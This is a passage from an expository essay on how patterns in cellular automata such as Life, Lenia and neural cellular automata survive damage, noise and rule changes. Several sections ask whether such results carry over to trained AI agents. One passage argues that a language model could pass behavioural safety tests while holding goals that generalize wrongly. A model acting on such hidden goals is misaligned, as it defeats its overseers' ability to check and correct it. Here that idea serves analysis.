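$$\text{new}(x,y) = \operatorname{maj}\{\,\text{old}(x,y),\ \text{old}(x,y+1),\ \text{old}(x+1,y)\,\}.$$

The same two-by-two island now disappears in three steps. North is at the top, and O marks a wrong cell.

```
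start    step 1   step 2   step 3
OO       O.       ..       ..
OO       OO       O.       ..
```

At the first step, the top-right cell has correct neighbours to its north and east, so the majority vote corrects it. The other three cells each have at least one wrong neighbour to the north or east, so they stay wrong until later steps, after the top-right cell has been corrected.

This works for an island of any size. The island fits inside a right-angled triangle with a vertical side on the west, a horizontal side on the south and a sloping side facing north-east. Every wrong cell on the outermost diagonal has correct cells to its north and east, so the whole diagonal is correct after one step. Errors don't spread outwards either. A cell just west of the triangle stays correct because it and its northern neighbour are both correct, and a cell just south of the triangle stays correct because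 it and its eastern neighbour are both correct. Beyond the sloping side, a cell and both of its relevant neighbours are correct. The triangle therefore loses one diagonal per step until nothing is left. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses the same shrinking triangles to repair part of the structure of a proposed quantum memory.

The lopsided neighbourhood matters most when new faults keep arriving. In the survey *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, Gács (2023) explains that under the symmetric five-cell vote, a large island of 1s can grow if faults produce 1s even slightly more often than 0s. Under Toom's rule, the island keeps shrinking at a constant speed, though more slowly than it would without faults.

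Toom proved that if a monotone two-state rule erases every finite island of errors, the correct state also survives sufficiently weak continuing noise. A rule is monotone if switching on more cells now never leaves fewer cells on at the next step. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) shows that, conversely, if a monotone rule fails to erase even one finite island, faults eventually take over the grid, however rare they are.

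Life's rule isn't monotone, because adding one live cell beside a block can leave the board empty. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Life in either direction.

Toom's rule preserves a value that nearly all the cells share, so it can store one bit: whether the grid started as all 0s or all 1s. A glider could not exist under this rule, because the rule erases any compact pattern of 1s on a background of 0s just as it would erase an error. The protection of the background also depends on the shape of the grid. On a torus, a complete row of wrong cells stays forever, because each of them has a wrong neighbour to its east. *A Toom rule that increases the thickness of sets* describes this limit and a modified rule that overcomes it.

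### Reliable computation from unreliable cells

In 1988, Gács and John Reif went from remembering one bit to running a program by building a three-dimensional automaton on top of Toom's rule. They started with any one-dimensional automaton, including one that can carry out any computation, and replaced each of its cells with a plane of identical copies. At every step, the cells in each plane first apply Toom's vote among themselves. Then each line of cells running across the planes applies the original one-dimensional rule. The vote corrects errors in the copies before the computation uses them, so errors have little chance to build up.

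Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, gives explicit numbers. The noise must satisfy a condition at every cell and every step: whatever has happened earlier, and whatever the other cells are doing at that moment, the chance that the cell's update breaks the rule is at most ε. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{32 \cdot 24^{8}}$$

and the planes are infinite, then the chance that any given cell differs from the correct computation at any given time is at most 96ε. The bound doesn't depend on how long the automaton has been running, so errors don't accumulate.

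The proof only covers fault rates up to about three in ten trillion. That limit is due more to the method of proof than to Toom's rule itself, since simulations suggest that the rule still works at a rate of 0.06.

The theorem about Toom's rule itself holds under a looser condition. Let 𝓔 be the random set of all the places and times at which an update breaks the rule. Then for every finite set *S* of places and times,

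$$\Pr\{S \subseteq \mathcal{E}\} \le \varepsilon^{|S|}.$$

This condition means that the chance that one particular update fails is at most ε, the chance that two particular updates both fail is at most ε², and so on. The faults needn't be independent or equally likely everywhere, and they may all switch cells to the same state. But large coordinated failures have to be extremely rare. If a common cause made a particular patch of 100 cells fail at once with probability ε, it would violate the condition, which allows a probability of at most ε¹⁰⁰.

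A claim that these results carry over to trained agents would therefore have third and fourth premises that are hard to satisfy. The third is that the agent has something like the many copies that correct one another, and the fourth is that the disturbances it meets are mostly small and scattered.

A finite computation doesn't need an infinite plane. For a computation that uses *S* cells and runs for *T* steps, Gács reports that the number of copies of each cell need only grow in proportion to log²(*ST*). But if every kind of fault is possible, no finite version lasts forever, because enough faults eventually coincide to erase whatever the grid was storing. In finite versions of Toom's automaton, the time this takes grows at least exponentially with the size of the grid.

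In one dimension, a simple vote no longer works. If a cell is at the edge of a long run of 1s in a row of 0s, its neighbours don't show which side is the error. For years, researchers conjectured that every one-dimensional automaton with noise of this kind must eventually lose all trace of its starting state. Gács refuted this with a far more complicated design, in which blocks of cells act together as the single cells of a second, more reliable automaton, blocks of those form a third, and so on. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* extended the design to cells that don't all update at the same moment.

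The rule does not specify where these blocks are. As in a glider, their organisation exists only in the states of the cells, so faults constantly damage it and the cells have to keep repairing it. The blocks therefore resemble a self-maintaining pattern much more closely than Toom's uniform background does, and they show that such a pattern can withstand unending noise. The noise can change the state of any cell, but it never changes the rule the cells follow to make repairs.

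## Designed, found and trained structure

Neural agents learn their structures, but people designed only some of the structures in cellular automata. Gács worked out his automaton in advance and could prove why it withstands noise, which nobody can do for a language model. The glider was found rather than designed, and gradient descent, the method that trains language models, has produced many of the more recent patterns.

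### From engineered to trained

Von Neumann designed his self-copying machine in detail. He divided the work among parts that read a stored description, build the machine it describes and copy the description into the new machine, then worked out arrangements of cells that would do each job. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) traces a line of hand-designed self-copiers that followed. Christopher Langton's loops, for example, are much simpler but lack von Neumann's universality, the ability to build other machines as well.

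Conway chose the rule of Life but didn't expect the glider, which his colleague Richard Guy spotted while they were following the R pentomino. Orbium, Lenia's round equivalent of the glider, also turned up by chance, when Chan was running random starting patterns. Chan then bred further species by adjusting the rule's parameters or editing a creature's shape. He kept the results that survived, stayed stable for a long time, looked attractive or were new. Chan had therefore already selected these hand-built creatures for persistence.

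A program can do the selecting instead. In the 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Jim Crutchfield and Peter Hraber used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidate rules and keeps the best, to find automata that settle every cell on whichever value the majority held at the start. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) covers both this work and neural cellular automata, where gradient descent sets all the numbers in the rule. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used models trained on images and text to guide the search. A trained network with no grid, such as a language model, is at the far end of the range.

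Patterns can also last without a person or procedure selecting them. Plantec and colleagues built Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which matter moves between cells but its total never changes. They ran the same 105 randomly chosen rules in both versions. In ordinary Lenia, most of the rules left the grid empty or filled it with a spreading mass, while in Flow-Lenia most produced compact patterns. A pattern in Flow-Lenia can still change shape or break apart, but it can't fade away, because the total amount of matter is fixed.

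### Choosing a structure and understanding it

The contrast between designed and learned structure mixes up two questions: who or what chose the structure, and whether anyone understands it.

People can explain how some cellular-automaton structures work even though nobody designed them. Beer and colleagues have mapped how all the processes in the glider depend on one another. In the majority automata, which nobody programmed, regions of live and dead cells grow or shrink until one kind takes over the grid, and Mitchell could describe this process as an algorithm.

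People can also choose something without understanding what it will do. Conway picked Life's rule but couldn't foresee how the R pentomino would develop. Chan selected Lenia's creatures by eye and suggests only possible mechanisms for their movement.

Trained automata are hard to understand, even though a typical one has only about 8,000 weights, which is tiny by the standards of AI. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) see this lack of interpretability as a pressing problem now that people are starting to use these automata outside toy models. According to Quanta Magazine, a network needs only 25 weights to reproduce Life's rule exactly, but learning a task usually requires a much larger network than performing it.

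For a transfer claim, understanding why a pattern persists matters more than whether someone designed it. The second premise requires knowing the mechanism behind that persistence, which we can know for a glider that nobody designed but may not know for a creature that somebody picked. A structure's origin still matters, because whatever selected the structure also determined which disturbances it had to withstand.

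### Creatures trained among obstacles

Gautier Hamon, Mayalen Etcheverry and colleagues used gradient descent to look for Lenia creatures that can travel among obstacles, and reported the results in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Science Advances, 2025).

Their world has two layers, one for the creature and one for the obstacles. A hand-written rule removes any of the creature's matter that an obstacle covers. The creature has no sensors, so an obstacle can affect it only by deforming it. Ten pairs of kernels and growth functions govern the creature's layer, with 132 parameters between them. The search adjusts 130 of these, together with the 40×40 patch of cells that the creature starts from. It works as follows:

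1. Try 40 random sets of parameters, and record where each one's matter ends up.
2. Pick a target position, usually a little farther away than any position reached so far.
3. Take the recorded set that came closest to the target. Four times out of five, also change it at random.
4. Run the automaton for 50 steps among randomly placed obstacles. Measure the squared difference between the final grid and a small disk at the target, and adjust the rule and the starting patch by gradient descent to reduce it. Do this 15 times if step 3 included a random change, and 125 times otherwise.
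5. Record where the new creature ends up, and go back to step 2.

The receding targets form a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks. Their variety also makes this a diversity search, since parameters that reach an unusual position may later be a good starting point for reaching another that gradient descent couldn't have reached directly. The obstacles occupy only the right half of the grid, so the search first produces patterns that hold together and move, and later produces patterns that can also survive collisions.

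A pattern that fades, spreads out or breaks up won't match the disk, so the loss directly penalises failure to persist. Hamon and colleagues call the target positions "goals", but these are goals of the search. Nothing in the finished creature specifies a destination, and the later tests don't measure whether it reaches one.

Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 sets of parameters. Of these, 486 gave moving creatures, 261 of which survived at least 95% of 50 trials with obstacles. Each trial lasted 2,000 steps, forty times as long as a training run, with 24 obstacles on the grid, including one in the creature's path. Random search, with the same number of simulations, tried 117,000 sets and found 30 moving creatures, 20 of which met the same survival threshold.

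Training was therefore far better at finding creatures that move. But the moving creatures it found were no more likely to pass the obstacle test; 54% passed, compared with two-thirds of the few that random search found. This may be because the creatures from random search were much slower, and slower creatures meet fewer obstacles in the same time.

The ten runs also varied widely in how many robust creatures they produced, even though they used the same training procedure and the same kind of obstacles. Two runs produced 183 of the 261 robust creatures. Six others produced 14 in total, and one of those six produced none.

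To "survive" a trial, a creature had to end it as a single compact mass, without vanishing or growing too much. The test measures persistence of form only loosely, because a creature that had stopped moving or turned into a different kind of creature could still pass.

### The 45 tests

Hamon and colleagues then tried nine kinds of disturbance at five strengths each. Three kinds changed the number, size or speed of the obstacles, three disturbed the cells' updates, two added noise to the starting patch, and one changed the creature's size. The table shows some of the results, each given as the average share of trials survived by the ten best creatures from each search. The best creatures were those that moved fastest among obstacles, out of those that scored above 0.95 on the basic test.

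| Disturbance | Trained | Random search | Hand-found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 stationary obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving half a cell per step | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Obstacles moving one cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving three cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Noise of size 1.0 in every update | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Noise of size 1.4 in every update | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
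| Strongest noise in the starting patch | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Creature shrunk to 15% of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Creature enlarged to 215% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All three groups do well against stationary obstacles, because creatures had to pass that kind of test to be included. The trained creatures do better than the others when the obstacles move, although no obstacles moved during training. At the highest speed, the trained creatures still fail about two-thirds of the trials.

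Strong update noise reverses the order. The hand-found creatures, from Chan's collection, survive more than half the trials under noise that kills nearly all the trained ones. Training against obstacles evidently did not make the trained creatures tough in general.

Part of the gap may come from the settings. The step size multiplies both the growth and the noise, and it is 0.1 in Chan's standard Orbium but ranges from 0.1 to 1 in the trained creatures. A creature with larger steps therefore receives more noise at each step. It can also regrow more between an obstacle's moves, which could favour the trained creatures when obstacles move. Hamon and colleagues warn that the comparison is difficult because nobody knows how much searching went into the hand-found collection.

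Repeating the whole search without obstacles gave a cleaner comparison. It produced creatures that were faster in open space but far less robust, especially against moving obstacles. The difference in robustness remained between creatures of equal speed. The original creatures' robustness therefore came largely from the obstacles in training rather than from learning to move fast.

Some abilities did appear without training. When the experimenters erased part of a creature, the creature grew back and moved off in a new direction. Many creatures also stayed separate when they ran into copies of themselves, although the search had only grown them alone. Hamon and colleagues suggest that the penalty for growing too large kept them apart, because a neighbour's cells also count as excess growth. But creatures started from a disk that was too small or too symmetrical often died.

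### Patterns trained to last and to regrow

Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a rule to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single live cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other twelve are hidden. A small network computes each cell's change from the numbers in that cell and its eight neighbours. At every step, a random half of the cells update.

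In the first version, training ran the automaton from the single cell for 64 to 96 steps, compared the result with the picture and adjusted the weights. The rule learned to produce a lizard at roughly the right moment, but the loss did not measure what happened afterwards. Some patterns later exploded, some decayed and a few happened to be almost stable.

The second version used a pool of earlier states, which starts as 1,024 copies of the single cell. Each round of training takes a few states from the pool, runs them, compares the results with the picture, adjusts the weights and puts the results back. Each round also replaces one state with a single cell, so that the rule doesn't lose the ability to grow a lizard from scratch. Since training can reuse a state many times, the rule now has to keep a finished lizard intact as well as grow a new one.

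The third version also erased patches from some of the states before running them, which trained the rule to fill in the gaps. One formula covers the second and third versions:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim \text{pool},\; d \sim D}\,\big\lVert\, v\big(F_\theta^{\,n}(d(s))\big) - y \,\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here *s* is a state from the pool, and *d* is a disturbance drawn from the perturbation distribution *D*. Applying the rule *F* with weights θ for *n* steps gives a new state, and the function *v* extracts its visible colours. The loss is the average squared difference between those colours and the picture *y*. In the second version, *d* leaves every state unchanged. Making patterns last instead of decay therefore required changing only the states on which training measures the error, without adding a term for stability.

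Patterns trained only to last often regrew lost parts. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine about a virtual butterfly that replaced a lost wing without being trained to regrow. This untrained ability can be fragile. In the 2026 forum thread *High-Res Neural Cellular Automata*, a reader reported destroying a picture of a cat with five strokes of the eraser. The developer, esychology, replied that training had never included damage and that regrowth was an emergent and "somewhat brittle" ability.

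Training against damage works better but can have odd results. When Mordvintsev trained a pattern to withstand damage to its eyes, it sometimes grew a third eye as a spare.

A pattern that looks healed may also differ from the original in its hidden values. The case study in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found no fixed resting state. The trained patterns kept oscillating, and after damage they appeared to settle into a different oscillation. The loss allows this because it compares only the visible colours with the target picture and does not constrain the hidden values.

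Training conditions can even determine which mechanism a system relies on. Sebastian Risi, Michael Levin and Ben Hartl gave a neural cellular automaton a memory, so that it could either store a picture cell by cell or produce it through its rule. Quanta Magazine reports that training for the picture alone led to storage. When the researchers added noise to the training, the system relied on the rule for much of the picture and could then learn a new one much faster.

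Later automata recover from severe damage. *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) describes a single rule that can grow any of the ten digits. After a digit loses a random half of its active cells, the rule restores it almost perfectly within 48 steps. Random losses usually leave some intact cells next to each gap, unlike an eraser stroke through the middle.

### An automaton that balances a pole

A trained automaton can also control something outside its grid. In *Towards Self-Organized Control*, Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021) used one to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, a standard reinforcement learning task. Eight cells on a 32×32 grid receive the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, two cells for each measurement. After 50 to 60 steps, two output cells give estimates of the future reward for pushing the cart left or right, and the automaton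 pushes it in the direction with the higher estimate.

They trained the rule, which has 1,854 parameters, by deep Q-learning. In this method, the estimate for an action should equal the reward it brings now plus a discounted estimate of the best that can follow:

$$Q(o,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a').$$

Here *o* is the current observation, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *o*′ the next observation and *a*′ a possible next action. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides.

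That equation has no term for a pattern's survival. Variengien and colleagues trained for survival by using a pool of earlier grids, half of which they damaged by filling a circle with random values. A grid still had to produce good estimates after running for a long time or just after losing part of its structure.

The trained automaton first organises its random starting grid into a stable layout, which it then uses to process the measurements. Variengien and colleagues tested one model 100 times under each condition. Without damage, it balanced the pole for 13,273 steps on average, though the results varied greatly from run to run. When they damaged the grid just after a new measurement came in, as in training, the average fell to 2,598. When damage could occur at any moment, the average fell to 392, even though damage was half as frequent.

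The timing of the damage explains much of this drop. In training, the automaton always had at least 50 steps to recover before its outputs were read. Damage at other times may leave it no chance to repair itself before the next action, so its measured robustness depends on when the damage occurs as well as how much there is.

This automaton is both a grid of locally interacting cells and a trained agent, so the supposed divide between the two doesn't apply to it. *BraiNCA* (2026) describes a newer example, an automaton with added long-range connections that learns to land a simulated spacecraft. The paper counts the automaton as successful if it earns a reward of at least 260 in a single landing, which measures skill at the task and not how long the automaton's organisation lasts. In another newer example, Zhang, Risi and Darlow's *Petri Dish NCA*, several neural cellular automata compete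 for space while gradient descent continues to adjust their rules.

### Persistence as a target and as a by-product

The difference lies in what training selects for. For the lizard, the loss rises if an old state has drifted or a damaged one has failed to heal. For Hamon's creatures, it rises if a collision breaks them up. The pole-balancing automaton is trained to give good estimates even from old and damaged grids. In each case, the designers made persistence part of the training objective.

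Neither pre-training nor post-training directly measures whether a language model would pursue the same outcome after a change in its circumstances, instructions or weights. If its goals are stable in this sense, that stability is a by-product of training for other objectives.

Patterns trained only to last often regrow after damage, which is some evidence that a system can withstand disturbances its training never included. But this regrowth can fail after a few strokes of an eraser, and creatures trained without obstacles coped with them much worse than creatures trained with them. Such extra robustness can also be unpredictable. In the noise tests, the trained and hand-found creatures differed greatly in their resistance to noisy updates, although nobody had selected either group for it.

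This weakens a transfer claim that starts from Hamon's creatures and concludes that a language model will keep its goals in unfamiliar situations. The creatures recover from collisions largely because training penalised those that didn't. The third premise would require training to have put comparable pressure on the model's goals. Ken Stanley, an AI researcher who has studied evolution, raised a related objection about biology in Quanta Magazine. He noted that evolution has no ideal fish to aim at, whereas the trainers of a neural cellular automaton supply the finished picture.

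One reply is that safety training selects for some stable behaviour. Developers can reward a model for refusing a dangerous request however the user words it, even when the user tries to persuade the model to comply. This has the same form as training on damaged lizards, with the altered wording as the disturbance *d* and the refusal as the target *y*. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can have a similar effect, because an agent that loses track of its task halfway through is less likely to earn the reward.

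The reply is right about behaviour, at least in situations similar to those in training. It is weaker for goals, because safety training scores what the model does, much as the lizard's loss scores only the visible colours, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model could therefore pass every such behavioural test with a goal that generalizes wrongly elsewhere. Even behaviour may not hold up when conditions change, as the pole-balancing automaton failed much sooner when familiar damage came at an unfamiliar moment.

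Training a model to give the same answer to many wordings of a question does not select for goals that would survive later training, unless developers also include the kind of weight changes that later training would make. The lizard's training damages the cells but never the rule that repairs them, so it likewise does not select for a rule that would survive being altered.

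## Changing the state and changing the rule in a cellular automaton

A formula separates damage to an automaton's cells from a change to the rule that updates them:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t;\,\theta).$$

Here *s* is the state of the whole grid at step *t*. The symbol θ stands for everything that determines how the grid updates, such as Life's neighbour counts, Lenia's kernel and growth function, the step size, and which cells update at each step. A state perturbation replaces *s* with a different state, and the same rule carries on from there. A rule perturbation replaces θ, and every later step uses the new version. (In a trained network, the activations correspond to the state and the weights belong to the rule.)

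Fatès (2010) makes the same distinction in *Does Life resist asynchrony?* and calls changes to how cells interact "structural perturbations". Nearly all the damage described so far was to the state.

### Surviving one and not the other

Life's rule consists of 18 yes-or-no entries. For each number of live neighbours from zero to eight, one entry determines whether an empty cell becomes live and another determines whether a live cell stays live. Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata*, count 262,144 possible rules of this form.

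Suppose we change one entry in the rule so that a live cell with three live neighbours dies. The table compares this change with removing a single live cell under the ordinary rule.

| Pattern | One live cell removed | Live cells with three live neighbours now die |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Recovers in one step | Vanishes in one step |
| Blinker | Vanishes in one step | Carries on as before |

Every cell of a block has three live neighbours, so the block depends on the changed rule entry. A blinker's live cells have only one or two live neighbours, so the blinker never uses that entry.

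A pattern alone on the board behaves exactly as before if the rule entries it uses stay the same. The block uses four: live cells with three live neighbours must stay on, and empty cells with none, one or two must stay off. The other 14 entries can take any value, so the block persists in 16,384 of the 262,144 rules. The blinker uses six entries, the eater seven and the glider ten, so the glider persists in only 256 rules. Yet in the earlier count, a smaller share of nearby single-cell flips changed the glider than changed the block. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) gives a method for deriving rules from a pattern's organisation in automata with larger neighbourhoods.

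A rule change can also do hidden harm. If the new rule never switches empty cells on, undisturbed blocks and eaters look the same as before, but neither can regrow a lost cell.

In smooth systems, the two kinds of robustness are partly linked. The state of Flint's program for the square root of two is its estimate *x*, and its step size η was 0.001. Each update multiplies a small error in *x* by about 1 − 16η, so the program corrects small errors at any positive step size below 0.125. In general, if a smooth system shrinks every small error around a resting point in this way, a sufficiently small change to its rule will at most shift that point slightly. But we can't infer how small the rule change must be from how much damage to its state the system can correct. In Life there are no small rule changes, because each entry in the rule table either flips or doesn't.

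If the disturbance that matters for the trained agent is a change to its rule, a transfer claim based on damage to a pattern's cells fails at the fourth premise.

### When a finer simulation kills the pattern

In Flint's program, a smaller step size only makes the answer take longer. Lenia's update has the same form as Euler's method, which approximates a smooth law of change with many short, straight steps. Shorter steps normally make the approximation more accurate, as in a simulation of billiard balls, and Chan expected the same of Lenia. He reported that Orbium's measurements levelled off as the step size shrank, as if approaching an ideal "true *Orbium*".

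Davis and Bongard found Lenia patterns that need a step size neither too large nor too small. Davis followed this up in *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* by running Orbium and a small glider called Scutium for 512 steps at several step sizes. Kojima and Ikegami (2023) tested Orbium at even smaller step sizes in *Implementation of Lenia as a Reaction-Diffusion System*. The table combines the results.

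| Pattern | Lasted at | Failed at coarser steps | Failed at finer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scutium | 0.33, and generally from about 0.245 to 0.978 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Wide glider, under the same kernel and growth function as Scutium | Around 0.1 | Tended to grow without limit | Vanished |
| Orbium | 0.01, 0.033 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.002 |

No single step size suits both Scutium and the wide glider. Even at 0.1, the wide glider can become unstable after thousands of steps.

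Scutium failed at a step size of 0.11 in less simulated time than it survived at 0.33, since 512 steps cover 56 units of time at 0.11 and 169 units at 0.33. Orbium survived at 0.033, but 512 steps at that size cover only 17 units. Chan's measurements went down to a step size of 1/2560, well below the 0.002 at which Kojima and Ikegami saw Orbium vanish. But each of his averages covers 300 steps, or about 0.12 units of time at 1/2560, so a slow collapse might not have shown up.

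Scutium also failed when Davis used a larger, smoother kernel, and it vanished after 410 steps when he stored the cell values with more decimal places. Orbium survived both refinements.

A pattern can also persist but behave differently. Davis and Bongard describe a "frog", in a variant of Lenia, that hops at a step size of 0.1, meanders at 0.025 and moves in a corkscrew at 0.0125.

#### The search for a cause

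Kojima and Ikegami suspected the clip, which cuts Lenia's cell values back to the range from 0 to 1. They compared ordinary Lenia with a variant called asymptotic Lenia, whose update is

$$A^{t+\Delta t} = A^t + \Delta t\,\big(T(K*A^t) - A^t\big).$$

The function *T* gives each cell a target between 0 and 1, and the cell moves part of the way towards it. With a step size of at most 1, the new value is a weighted average of the old value and the target, so it stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. In this variant, the glider vanished at a step size of 0.5 but survived at 0.002.

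They then guessed that Orbium needs clipping at a particular interval. They tested this by running ordinary Lenia with a step size of 0.002 but applying the upper limit only once every 0.1 units of time. Orbium still failed. When they removed the upper limit, Orbium unexpectedly survived at 0.002, but the same change at 0.1 made it collapse. The upper limit therefore harms Orbium at very fine steps, although Orbium depends on it at the usual step size.

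Clipping can't be the whole explanation. *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia* (Davis, 2024) describes a glider in a system without clipping that lasts for 100 steps at a step size of 0.2 but vanishes sooner at 0.17 and 0.26. Davis also mapped which combinations of step size and kernel size let the glider persist. The border between survival and failure looks fractal, with new detail at each magnification, so the glider's survival at two close settings is weak evidence that it would survive at a setting between them.

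Davis suspects that "you get what you select for", meaning that gliders reflect the conditions under which people found or evolved them. If he is right, Scutium is a product of coarse steps, much as Hamon's creatures are products of their obstacles. He proposed to test this by evolving some gliders at varied settings and others at fixed ones, then checking whether the first group tolerates a wider range.

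### Chan's comparison

Chan contrasts patterns in standard cellular automata, such as Life, with those in "geometric" ones, such as Lenia, whose cells respond to a wide, scalable neighbourhood. His table covers structure and dynamics as well, but its rows on sensitivity come to this:

| | Standard (such as Life) | Geometric (such as Lenia) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to damage | Fragile | Resilient |
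| Response to mutation | Sensitive | Tolerant |
| Rules that support the patterns | Particular ones | A wide variety |
| Response to a changed rule | Sensitive | Adaptive |

Anyone reading down a column might conclude that robustness to damage and robustness to rule changes go together.

Chan has evidence that Lenia's creatures adapt to some rule changes. Replacing Orbium's kernel and growth function with smooth functions of a different kind had no visible effect. A creature called Paraptera survives at μ = 0.3 for every σ from 0.0393 to 0.0515, although its gait changes. It jumps at the upper end of this range and walks at lower values. Near the lower end it moves chaotically and often becomes badly deformed before recovering, and below the range it disintegrates.

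The step-size results fit the table less well. Orbium survives a tenfold change in step size, from 0.01 to 0.1, but Scutium fails when the step size falls from 0.33 to 0.11. Chan's label "rule change adaptive" therefore applies only to particular creatures and parameters.

Scutium disappears as the simulation gets closer to the smooth system it approximates, so it apparently doesn't exist in that system. Its step size is therefore as much a part of what sustains it as μ and σ. For a creature that also exists in the smooth system, one could reasonably defend the table by saying that the step size belongs to the simulation and not to Lenia's rule.

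The Life column also needs qualifying, because sensitivity to rule changes depends on the pattern. Altering any of ten entries in the 18-entry rule table disrupts the glider, but altering any of 14 entries has no effect on a lone block.

### Updating cells in random order

In ordinary Life, all cells update together. Researchers have tried updating one randomly chosen cell at a time, or letting each cell update with probability α at each step and otherwise keep its value. Both are rule perturbations, because they change θ while leaving the cells' present values alone. (The noise that Hamon's team added to every update is closer to a state perturbation repeated at each step.)

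Fatès (2018) explains in *Asynchronous cellular automata* that still lifes survive asynchronous updating. The rule would leave every one of their cells unchanged, so it makes no difference which cells update. The eater is a still life, so it survives too as long as nothing hits it, even though losing one cell from its bottom row would destroy it. Blinkers don't survive, because their cells have to change together.

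A glider depends on timing in the same way. At every step two of its cells switch off and two others switch on. In the drawing, *a* is one of the glider's five live cells and *b* is an empty cell.

```
.a.
b.O
OOO
```

At the next step, *a* should switch off because it has one live neighbour, and *b* should switch on because it has three, including *a*. If *a* updates first, *b* has only two live neighbours and stays off. If *b* updates first, *a* has two live neighbours and stays on. Either way, the glider does not form its next shape.

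When each cell updates with probability α, all four changes happen together with probability α⁴. At α = 0.98 this is about 92%, so the first missed change comes, on average, at about the 13th step.

Fatès found that Life, started from a random board, settles into sparse, still patterns when α is above about 0.911. Below that, a labyrinth of live cells spreads across the grid. *Nonsynchronous updating in the multiverse of cellular automata* (2015) reports the same kind of labyrinth when cells update one at a time. About 44% of cells are live, and Life's usual patterns are gone.

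Gliders can still form by chance. Gunji, Ohzawa and Tanaka (2021), in *Probabilistic Logic Gate in Asynchronous Game of Life with Critical Property*, counted them during the first 100 steps from random starts. Gliders were most common when cells skipped about 13% of their updates, near the point where the labyrinth takes over, but they tended to break up.

In *Perturbing the Topology of the Game of Life Increases its Robustness*, Fatès and Morvan tried all 512 arrangements of a three-by-three square on an otherwise empty board, with α at one half. Arrangements with five live cells, which include the glider, grew into a labyrinth in about 8% of runs on average. When they also cut 6% of the links between neighbouring cells, that figure fell to 0.09%. A second rule change can therefore offset part of the damage from the first, and testing each change separately would not reveal this.

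People can also design a rule that works whatever order the cells update in. In *Asynchronous Game of Life*, Lee, Adachi and colleagues built an eight-state automaton that reproduces Life exactly under any update order. Fatès describes the general method, due to Katsuhiko Nakamura, in which each cell stores its current state, its previous state and a counter that shows whether the cell is ahead of or behind its neighbours. Storing the timing in the state removes the dependence on a shared clock, but a state perturbation could now corrupt a cell's counter.

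### Obstacles as state or as rule

The obstacles in Hamon's experiments, which have their own layer and their own rule, could count as either kind of perturbation. If *A* is the creature's layer and *O* the obstacle layer, we can write the update in two ways:

$$(A,O)_{t+1} = f\big((A,O)_t;\,\theta\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_{t+1} = g\big(A_t;\,\theta, O_t\big).$$

Adding an obstacle perturbs the state if the state includes both the creature's layer and the obstacle layer (left), but changes the rule at certain places if the state is the creature's layer alone (right). The creature's cells change in exactly the same way under both descriptions.

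Hamon's creatures can't alter an obstacle, so the obstacle acts on them much as a fixed parameter would. This gives some reason to prefer the right-hand version. In Life, by contrast, a glider can destroy a block it hits, and both consist of ordinary cells under one rule.

Even so, passing the obstacle test doesn't show that a creature would withstand a new growth function. An obstacle suspends the usual rule only in the cells it covers. The rest of the creature still follows the rule it was trained with and can use it to recover. A change to μ or to the step size affects every cell, so no part of the creature still follows the original rule.

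### The metapixel

The OTCA metapixel, which Brice Due published in 2006, is a Life pattern that imitates a single cell. It measures 2,058 cells on each side. An array of metapixels forms a larger grid whose cells switch on and off, and each step of the larger grid takes 35,328 ordinary steps. Unusually, a user can set the metapixel to follow any Life-like rule.

Ghassaei explains how it works. Two columns of slots, one for births and one for survival, hold the imitated rule, with a slot for each number of live neighbours. To imitate Life, the user puts an eater in slot 3 of the birth column and in slots 2 and 3 of the survival column. The metapixel then works out its next state as follows:

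1. A train of nine small spaceships travels round the edge, and each live neighbour removes one of them.
2. The remaining spaceships meet another coming the other way. The place where they collide depends on how many are left, and the collision sends a glider to the matching slot in each column.
3. If the slot has an eater, the eater absorbs the glider. If not, the glider hits a beehive and leaves a pond in the slot.
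4. Another spaceship later passes through each column. A pond stops it, while a clear path means that the count allows a birth or survival.
5. Further collisions combine these results with the metapixel's present state and switch it on or off if necessary.

Removing the eater from slot 3 of a metapixel's survival column changes seven live cells but not Life's rule, so it is a state perturbation for the small cells. Removing it in every metapixel is a rule perturbation for the larger grid, and it is the same rule change as in the table of blocks and blinkers. A block of four live metapixels would vanish at the next large step, while a blinker of three would keep oscillating.

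Other small changes affect the larger grid differently. A still life called a boat stores whether the metapixel is on or off, so adding or removing it at the right moment changes the larger grid's state. Damage elsewhere may break the metapixel, so that it no longer follows any Life-like rule. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (Myreen and Carneiro, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that a similar construction imitates Life correctly, but the proof applies only while the underlying grid runs undisturbed.

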